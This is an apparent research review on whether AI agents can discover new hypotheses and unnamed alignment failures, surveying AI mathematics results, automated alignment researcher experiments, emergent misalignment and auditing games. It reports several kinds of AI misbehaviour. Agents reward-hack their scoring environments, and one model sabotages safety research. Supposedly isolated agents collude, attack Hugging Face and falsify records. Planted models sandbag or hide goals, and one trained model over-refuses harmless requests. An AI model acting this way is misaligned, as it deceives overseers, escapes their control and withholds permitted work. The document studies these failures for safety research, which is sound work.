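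An internal Anthropic model found the central algorithm. Earlier researchers had shown that both problems reduce to computing a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin matrices, which are tables of numbers. A method from 1982 computes every entry by repeatedly splitting the multiplication into smaller pieces, like a branching tree. The new algorithm skips each branch that none of the chosen entries depends on. The proof shows that the chosen entries share enough branches for this to reduce the work meaningfully. With less overlap, they could together have depended on nearly every branch, and skipping the rest would have saved almost nothing.

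The answer is a new claim in existing terms, the second of the three grades of unanticipated hypothesis, between a new combination and a claim that needs a new concept. Anyone in the field could have stated it, but most would have thought it false. The method is mainly a new combination of the 1982 algorithm with known reductions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, but with other algebraic identities that did not work.

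An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, which are secure only if a related problem is hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It wrote 16 million tokens without human input.

### Faster multiplication and a surprise about distance

The fast Fourier transform, which engineers use to process sound and images, takes about n log n steps for n numbers. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) explains how it can also be used to multiply large numbers quickly. A program splits two numbers into lists of digits, transforms both lists, multiplies them position by position, transforms the result back and carries the digits. No one had improved on n log n for the Fourier transform since the 1960s, and many experts believed n log n was also the best possible for multiplication.

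In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that beat this bound for both problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new number of operations as roughly n times (log n)^0.9999999999999. In November OpenAI proved that the minimum for the Fourier transform is about n times the square root of log n. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that this result applies to a standard model of computing in which each step forms a weighted sum of two available values. For an input of about a million numbers, log n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, although the formula ignores constant factors.

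These answers were also new claims in existing terms. The same is true of OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, although he knew of no strong argument for that. They had considered a larger exponent and thought it unlikely, so the proof showed that they had misjudged a known possibility.

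OpenAI's model reached another unexpected answer by combining distant fields. Paul Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Physics World reports that the model exceeded this limit using ideas from algebraic number theory, although the question is in elementary geometry. In The Decoder, the number theorist Arul Shankar credits AI models with "original ingenious ideas", while the mathematician Thomas Bloom notes that the proof contains no fundamentally new geometric ideas. Both can be right, because a combination of ideas can be original even when specialists already know each one.

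### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a known estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that four machine checks found no errors. Colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, soon produced a version of about 76,000 lines.

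Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the novelty was in the method rather than the answer. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof is based on one that Sergei Stepanov used for an analogous problem about functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on repeated zeros, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated this repetition with a chain of theta lifts, an operation that number theorists already knew. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X links for a sum of length X.

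This looks like a new combination, with new claims about how its parts behave. It is too early to rule out a new concept, because people are still working out the argument. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked full proofs for thirteen of the statements it needed.

Claude had already made progress on a related question about primes earlier in the year. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one. According to Anthropic, Claude produced the result unintentionally after being asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and was at first sceptical of it. An agent that discards ideas that seem improbable could therefore lose correct ones before anyone else sees them.

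### Has an AI introduced a new concept?

Among these results, the best candidate for an idea that goes beyond training is a code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on it for many years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing a message with extra information so that a reader can detect errors by checking small parts of it. Moshkovitz found the new code quite unlike those researchers had used before, but suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists.

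The code can be defined in existing mathematical language, but that does not make it only an elaborate combination of existing ideas, because mathematicians have always introduced concepts by defining new objects in old terms. A group, for example, is defined using only a set and a rule for combining its members. The concept became important because it helped people see what many different problems had in common. It is unclear whether the new code will do anything similar, because almost nobody had understood the proof when Aaronson wrote about it in October.

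Clear cases of the most extreme grade are therefore hard to find in mathematics, where a precise question always comes with enough vocabulary to state its answer. In alignment, researchers might have to notice that several odd behaviours belong to one failure mode before they could state any question about them.

### Hypotheses confirmed in the laboratory

In experimental science, people have to test an AI's hypothesis with experiments. In 2025 José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on a language model, how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not yet published it. Within two days the system's leading hypothesis matched their finding. The pieces of DNA borrow tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, and the tail determines which bacteria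 they can enter.

However, the same group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA use viral tails, and the system had access to it. The system only had to suggest that the tails come from many different viruses. This was a useful new combination, but fairly close to what had already been published.

Google and Yale University reported a more novel case later that year. They used C2S-Scale, a language model trained on cell data, to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and look for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug had no effect alone, but combined with a low dose of the immune signal it increased the relevant marker by about 50 percent. Earlier work had linked the drug's target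 to the immune system, but the researchers knew of no report of this particular effect.

That claim was new but used existing concepts. The researchers had already chosen the effect to look for, the conditions and the set of drugs, so the model had to find the best answer within a search they had designed.

### Answering a question and posing one

People had already posed the questions behind all of these results and had a way to test each answer. A mathematician can check a proof, and a biologist can measure what a drug does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". No one can definitely test a claim that a model has no undescribed failure mode. Someone could define "failure" precisely enough for a proof, but the definition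 would cover only what its author had thought to include.

Public announcements do not even show how often AI systems succeed on questions that people have posed. OpenAI released 372 results in October, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of problems its models failed to solve.

Still, a model that can answer questions may also be able to pose them, because solving a hard problem requires asking many smaller questions that nobody else has asked. The Unique Games proof needed an unfamiliar code, and the 3SUM proof depended on asking which branches of an old algorithm were unnecessary. In the 3SUM case, the model produced the main idea without human input, whereas Terence Tao imagines large collaborations in which people keep the creative parts of mathematics (Willison, 2026).

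That case is also encouraging because the model was asked to improve some constructions and instead found that they relied on a false assumption. An AAR trying to improve a safety test might similarly discover that the test relies on a mistake. The case is probably the best evidence so far that agents could help with questions nobody has asked them.

There are two reasons for caution. First, cryptographers had stated their assumption, whereas a safety team may not realise it is making one. Second, the model could show that it was right, because a fast algorithm disproves the claim that none exists. Intermediate steps in a proof can also be judged by whether they bring the theorem closer, but an agent that suspects a new kind of failure has no theorem to work towards.

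Developers could pose part of the problem as a question by asking an agent to find any situation in which a model does serious harm, whatever the cause. This resembles searching for a counterexample. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed, was short enough for other mathematicians to verify easily. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, called it "exactly the kind of thing" he would expect AI to be able to do.

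If an agent found a case where a model deletes a user's files without permission, people would recognise the harm even without a name for its cause. They would be less likely to recognise a failure that looks like good behaviour. For example, a model might give sensible advice in every conversation while gradually making its users less able to judge that advice. No single transcript would show this failure, so someone would first have to think of comparing the users' judgement over time.

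## What teams of automated alignment researchers have done with known failures

In two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, people chose the problems and the tests, and gave teams of automated alignment researchers (AARs) a score to raise. The results show how well agents can devise fixes for known failures, and how similar the ideas of several copies of one model can be.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

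Wen and colleagues asked their agents to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. This problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model, called the teacher, had 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model, called the student, had 4 billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher labelled a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the student had to learn from the labels without picking up the mistakes.

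The score is called the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on correct labels. In a hypothetical case where the teacher is 60 percent accurate and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 75 percent scores 0.75.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace but could read the others' findings and reuse their code.

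This comparison favors the agents. The two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the two people each worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents never saw the correct test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they could keep whatever happened to suit those particular test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods rather than for a final check.

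The methods' performance on other tasks is therefore more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical solutions and computer code, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and that the code score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

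Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They identify the method as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial does not show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* instead presents the trial as the winning method failing in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method the most effective one. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not extract the model's preferences well enough, and they tested only one simple way of doing so. They also concede that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

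### Measuring how widely the agents searched

To see whether the nine agents were trying different things, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method. These included self-training (in which the student learns from its own predictions), data filtering, combining several models, and "other". At each stage they calculated the entropy of the agents' distribution over the families, a measure of variety that other researchers have applied to models' stories. If pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i, the entropy in bits is

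H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose seven of the nine agents are working on self-training, one on data filtering and one on combining models. The shares are 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9, so the entropy is 0.282 + 0.352 + 0.352, or about 0.99 bits. The agents' work is then about as varied as an even split between two families, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy would be zero if all nine agents worked in the same family and 3.17 bits if each worked in a different one.

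The researchers gave each agent in one team a different starting direction and gave the agents in another team none. The directions were vague, such as using tools for examining a model's internal activity or thinking about giving some training examples more weight. The agents with directions kept exploring different families of methods. Those without directions soon converged on a few, such as self-training, and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

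Each condition had only one team, so some of the difference could be luck. But ideas were also heavily skewed towards self-training during the system's development, when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. There were no results to imitate when Claude wrote these ideas, so the agents' habit of building on one another's successes cannot be the whole explanation, and the model itself seems biased towards certain ideas.

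People supplied the directions that prevented this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful role a human played in the research, though people had also chosen the problem and built the score. The need for directions is partly good news, because a vague hint takes almost no effort to write. A laboratory could similarly assign each agent a different area in which to look for new failure modes. But the agents would then be spread over areas somebody had listed, and an unnamed failure mode might belong to none of them.

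Entropy has a related weakness as a measure of originality. If all nine agents had invented methods unlike each other and unlike anything in the literature, Claude would have had to classify all nine as "other". The entropy would then have been zero, the same as if every agent had proposed self-training. High entropy shows that a team is covering many known families of methods, but not whether it has gone beyond them.

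### Ten failure modes and 1,601 methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, worked much closer to the everyday work of making models safe. The title of an earlier version included "Reliably" but not "Well-characterized". The newer title describes the work better because the agents worked only on the ten benchmarked failure modes mentioned earlier.

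For each failure mode, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing ways to train the failure out of a small model. Before each experiment, the agent had to write a short paper that explained its method and cited at least five earlier works. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and shared the result with the other agents. The researchers forbade agents from copying good behaviour from a stronger model and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

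The researchers measured each failure mode with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90, 40 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks gets 33 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 47. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark gets zero, so agents could not succeed by working only on the easiest test.

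The best methods closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap across the ten failure modes. In every case, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, in which another AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure mode.

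These checks make it unlikely that the agents had just memorised quirks of the benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the visible ones. They give the example of a model that lies under pressure and one that lies because it was instructed to. Both are deceptive, but a remedy for one may not work on the other. The deception benchmarks tested lying under pressure, so the agents' success on them is not evidence about lying on instruction, let alone about a kind of lying that nobody has described.

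### Convergence on the literature

For each failure mode, the agents mostly settled on one training approach. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on work published in 2023. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each problem.

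The agents could change methods in response to their scores. On jailbreaks and on the failure they call concealing uncertainty, they first trained models to imitate good answers, then switched to preference optimisation once it performed better.

Convergence did not obviously hurt their results either. Chen and colleagues also measured entropy over families of methods drawn from the literature on each failure mode. Averaged over the ten runs, it stayed around half its maximum and drifted down slightly while the scores kept rising. They found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did. The agents reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the exploratory phase is the productive one. That inference is weak because the variety of ideas barely changed over the run, and early improvements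 are usually the easiest to find in a search.

They then tried what had worked for Wen and colleagues, giving the agents different starting points. On jailbreaks, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. The teams with five different ideas began with more variety (1.9 bits) than those with a shared idea (1.5 bits), but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, which is about the variety when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family. The teams with no human idea finished with the highest average score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

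Different starting points helped a great deal in one study and not at all in the other. The reason is unclear because the studies used different models and problems, and only Chen and colleagues' agents began with a literature survey. One family of methods may be best against jailbreaks, in which case the agents were right to converge on it. A team should stop exploring once its scores show that it has found something good, but a team looking for unnamed failure modes has no such signal. If it narrows its search for some other reason, it misses failure modes with no compensating benefit.

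A smaller experiment on sycophancy suggests that trying more methods does not always make up for a narrow search. The researchers restricted one team to plain imitation training but gave it complete freedom over the data. That team proposed more methods than any other in the comparison, but its best closed only 4.5 percent of the gap. When the researchers allowed one additional training objective, the figure rose to 18.7 percent, and with no restrictions it was 26.4 percent. They ran each condition only once. The researchers imposed this restriction deliberately, but an assumption shared by all the agents could limit a search in the same way without anyone noticing.

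The agents also seem to have depended on what people had already written. In single runs on sycophancy without internet access, a team with a literature survey closed 29.4 percent of the gap and a team without one closed 20.7 percent. Chen and colleagues call this only suggestive, because repeated runs of the same condition can differ by more than that amount. If the difference holds up, it is a reason for caution about unnamed failure modes, which have no literature to survey.

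### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failure modes and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failure modes, and the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

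The authors say this is not a direct comparison, mainly because the people could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failure modes, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, but some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction that one trial run would have revealed. The participants may also not represent the strongest researchers, since those at leading laboratories have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

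The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 percentage points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

The headline figures can also mislead. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average over several runs, while six people's methods averaged 20 percent. This compares the best methods from long searches with the typical human proposal. According to the same summary, the best AAR method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

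The best human idea for reducing deception was much like the agents' winning method. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without it. The agents' method also used pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. These pairs made the model's response depend on whether the statement was true, which kept it from learning to contradict whatever a user added.

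Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that current AARs may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but they warn that the experiment does not test whether human ideas help at all. Every run included an initial survey of human research, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding one more human idea to the many the agents already had.

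Three Claude models also rated the proposals for surprise on a scale from 1 to 100. On sycophancy, the agents' winning method scored 39 and the human idea 36. On power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. On this scale, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 41 to 60 means an adaptation that is not immediately obvious. So the agents were no less original than the people here, but neither group was very original. Both were trying to find something that worked within half an hour of training, so they had little reason to take risks. The agents' ratings rose when the researchers required every proposal to pass a novelty threshold.

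### Surprises

Wen and colleagues' study provides the best evidence that agents can go beyond what people expect. The agents succeeded in many directions that the authors had expected to fail. Most of the successful ideas were simple and intuitive, but the authors describe a few as "alien". In one of these, which scored 0.75, an agent rated each training example by how well the teacher's label fitted the student's internal representation of the data, partly by checking whether examples that the student represented in similar ways had received the same label. It then trained the student on the higher-rated half.

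A specialist would recognise each ingredient, so the method is a new combination of known ideas, the least demanding grade of unanticipated hypothesis. The authors found that the agents' methods took much less time to understand and verify than to invent. Still, trying combinations that people would have dismissed might also help agents look for failure modes.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers had not predicted any of these, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. These tricks are more directly relevant to unnamed failure modes than the high scores are, because each one exposed a weakness that the test's designers had overlooked. Finding such weaknesses is part of what a safety team would want from an AAR.

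This evidence is limited. The agents found these weaknesses because exploiting them raised the score, and people, not the agents, recognised the tricks as reward hacking. By the time of the later study, researchers knew to look for such behaviour. Chen and colleagues had a monitor check the agents' work for ten listed kinds of cheating and for anything else suspicious. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and none of those 39 became a reported result. The monitor may have missed other attempts, since it was another Claude model and may have overlooked some of the same things as the agents. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about research agents in general, whose findings are correlated evidence because the agents share weights, training and data.

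### What happens without a test

Both studies measure how well agents invent new methods for fixing named failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents need a benchmark to optimise against, and they propose training models to forecast rare or new failures. In their experiments, the agents' remedies carried over to other benchmarks only when the agents had to satisfy several different tests at once. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, and had only one benchmark to improve. Its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0 percent on a second benchmark for the same failure and made the model 11.9 percent worse on a third.

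Jan Leike, one of Wen's co-authors, is optimistic that more alignment work can become measurable. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that researchers have already found ways to measure progress in several areas, and that in others they could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise for it, and refine it until it is hard to exploit. This could greatly extend what AARs can do about failures that people can describe. But refining a scoring guide helps with a failure that no one has identified only if the agents' attempts happen to reveal it.

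Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to the plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, reaches 72 percent. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not extend to alignment overall, because the agent targeted the same ten failures that the audit measured. Anthropic's full training presumably also addresses problems outside those ten, which the comparison does not count.

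In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The submission with the highest score closed 48 percent of the gap on the researchers' combined measure. It was safer on nine of the ten measures, but the researchers rejected it because it had also become more likely to refuse harmless requests. They had expected agents to find this shortcut and had added a test for it before the run began. The best submission they accepted closed less than 22 percent of the gap, and every submission that scored between the two failed the same test.

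## How unnamed failure modes have been found, and whether AI auditors can find them

Researchers can test for shortcuts they expect agents to find. Since early 2025, they have also come across several failures that hardly anyone expected. How people found these failures suggests what an AAR would have to do to find the next one.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a little bad training in one narrow area can make a model behave badly in many others, which they called emergent misalignment. They took GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's stronger models at the time, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on a small dataset in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that the model afterwards sometimes praised Nazis, lied about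 facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

Betley describes the discovery in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*. The team was studying whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training, and already had a paper good enough to publish. While adding experiments to it, Betley returned to one that had failed because OpenAI's automatic filter had rejected the training file, and removed the most suspicious examples until the file passed. Betley planned to ask the new model about its code, but also asked how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. A colleague, Anna Sztyber, suggested checking whether the rating was accurate. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, but when they asked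 for three thoughts about humans and AIs, one of its answers was clearly misaligned.

Betley thinks the team was very lucky. A stricter filter would have left a smaller training file, and with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000 the effect is very weak. The final wording of the "three thoughts" question produces a misaligned answer about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, ten answers have a 40 percent chance of including a misaligned one, and a hundred have a 99 percent chance. An AAR can easily collect a hundred answers, so it would depend less on luck at this step. But it would first need a reason to ask a model trained on code what it thinks about humans, and Betley does not know why the question came up.

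Evans told Qureshi (2026), in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that no theory or argument he knew of had predicted the result. In a small survey the team ran before publishing, researchers who had not heard about the result did not expect it either. Some people later called it obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who found it "fairly straightforward" that a model trained to work against people in one area would do so in others, and argues that most people who made such comments were misremembering what they had believed.

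A survey made in advance is better evidence than hindsight. It shows that researchers thought the result unlikely when asked, though a few may have considered it before. Since nobody has pointed to an earlier statement of the idea, "unconceived" is still the most plausible label. Yet the idea was a new claim that needed no new concept, and any alignment researcher in 2024 could have written it down in one sentence.

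Later work has found similar effects from other kinds of training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow medical, financial and sports data, and between 27 and 35 percent of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found a weaker effect from data that contained only aesthetic preferences, with about 6 percent of the model's coherent answers misaligned. Evans is unsure whether such a weak effect deserves the same name. A safety team that had responded to the first discovery by screening out malicious training examples would have let the aesthetic preference data through, because none of it was malicious.

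The effect can also arise without an artificial dataset. Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during fairly realistic training, became misaligned more broadly, and tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers gave it real work. In another case, Anthropic trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, for internal safety tests, and was already using them when it discovered some unintended misalignment.

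### Discoveries that followed

Evans's team made another discovery by accident while trying to understand some odd results. They had fine-tuned a model to use obsolete nineteenth-century names when answering questions about birds. After only about 200 examples, the model began to behave as if it were living in that century. It named the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressed the period's views about women. Probably no one had conceived of this effect beforehand either. It appears in some models but not others, and the team does not yet know why.

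Emergent misalignment also led the team to test deliberately whether training data with no bad behaviour in it could make a model misaligned. They wrote 90 harmless answers about things like favourite music, which together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. A model trained on them gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the data contained no politics. An AAR would be well placed to make discoveries of this kind because it can take a surprising result and vary one ingredient at a time, but it needs somebody to have found that first result.

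In subliminal learning, also reported in 2025, a model passes on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers that might be associated with owls and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then preferred owls about 60 percent of the time. The effect was much weaker or absent when the two models did not come from the same original model. Evans takes this as evidence that the numbers contain no message that any model could read. He tentatively suggests that a change in a model's preferences slightly changes the numbers it writes, and that training a close relative to write the same numbers shifts its preferences in the same direction.

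If an AAR generates training data for a related model, it could pass on a fault in this way, and a reviewer who read every example would see nothing wrong. How often this would happen is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. However, Evans says his team also produced it in tiny networks that recognise handwriting.

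Nobody seems to have described subliminal learning beforehand, though there is no known survey of what researchers expected. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had published a related idea in 2015, when they showed that a student network could learn to recognise a handwritten 3 without seeing one, just from a teacher network's probabilities for images of other digits. Somebody probably also had a hunch before the owl experiment, since it would be a strange one to run without suspecting that unrelated data can carry a preference. "Unconceived" is the best label for this case too, but a less certain one.

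*Conditional misalignment* is a clearer case of an untested idea. It examined three remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing the bad data with a larger amount of good data and training on good data afterwards. The treated models did well on standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad data. Evans gives the example of a model trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It suggested freelancing when a user asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when the user asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

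Researchers already knew that a model could be trained to behave badly only in response to a trigger. Anthropic had deliberately trained such models for its *Sleeper Agents* study in January 2024. The new finding was that ordinary safety fixes can create these triggers by accident. Researchers had to keep testing a fixed model after it had passed its tests to discover this.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

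In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they used it to help one another cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, most often to learn how the test was scored so that they could deceive the scoring system.

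This discovery came from investigating an incident, not from a theory or a planned safety test. According to an OpenAI presentation that Greenblatt cites, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

No one surveyed expectations beforehand. The nearest thing is *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, in which Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong before she began: the scale of the agents' cooperation, how much they messaged one another, their goals, their efforts to falsify records of their actions, and their willingness to help one another at their own expense. Some, for example, risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Cotra wrote the list afterwards, but people who know an outcome usually exaggerate how well they foresaw it, and she reports foreseeing it poorly.

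How to classify this episode depends on how specifically one describes it. Researchers had discussed collusion between AI systems for years and knew reward hacking well, so the idea that agents might cooperate to cheat was known, though nobody had tested it at this scale. Possibly no one had conceived of the self-sacrifice. An AAR could have listed the general worry about collusion from memory, but to find this failure it would also have had to doubt that the agents were isolated and look for traffic between them.

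### Planting a flaw for auditors to find

These cases are too few and too varied to show how reliably anyone finds unexpected failures. Researchers therefore also run auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective, and three of four human teams discovered it. Another game that year tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify which ones were sandbagging.

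A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh each time, and reported that the agents could uncover hidden goals. In January 2026 it reported that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. In April it described introspection adapters, trained additions to a model that make it report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning.

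The most detailed results for automated auditors come from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and secretly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that showed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the copies not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

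The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged at least one guess correct. Each auditor tried each model 16 times.

| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
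| Conversation and many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

In the last setup, a helper model wrote the openings. When the auditor had to write its own, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two thirds of runs it never tried to. Tools for examining the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the helper's openings. On the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and received the stricter training against confession, the average across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

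### Which flaws the auditors missed

Auditors usually found behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattery and self-promotion. They did much worse on behaviours that appear only in particular situations. One model was planted with scepticism about AI regulation, which it expressed only when discussing specific legislation. In one version of that model, auditors limited to conversation identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Auditors rarely found this until they used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model generated users from Anthropic.

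Some auditors had the evidence and still missed the flaw. One model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but auditors took it for sycophancy, a failure mode they already knew. Darwin seems to have made a similar mistake when he read Galton's theory in terms of his own. In another case, a tool pointed to features connected with competitive programming, but the auditors asked general questions about puzzles and missed that the model was writing programs that worked only on the test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy, while "generating the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities is hard".

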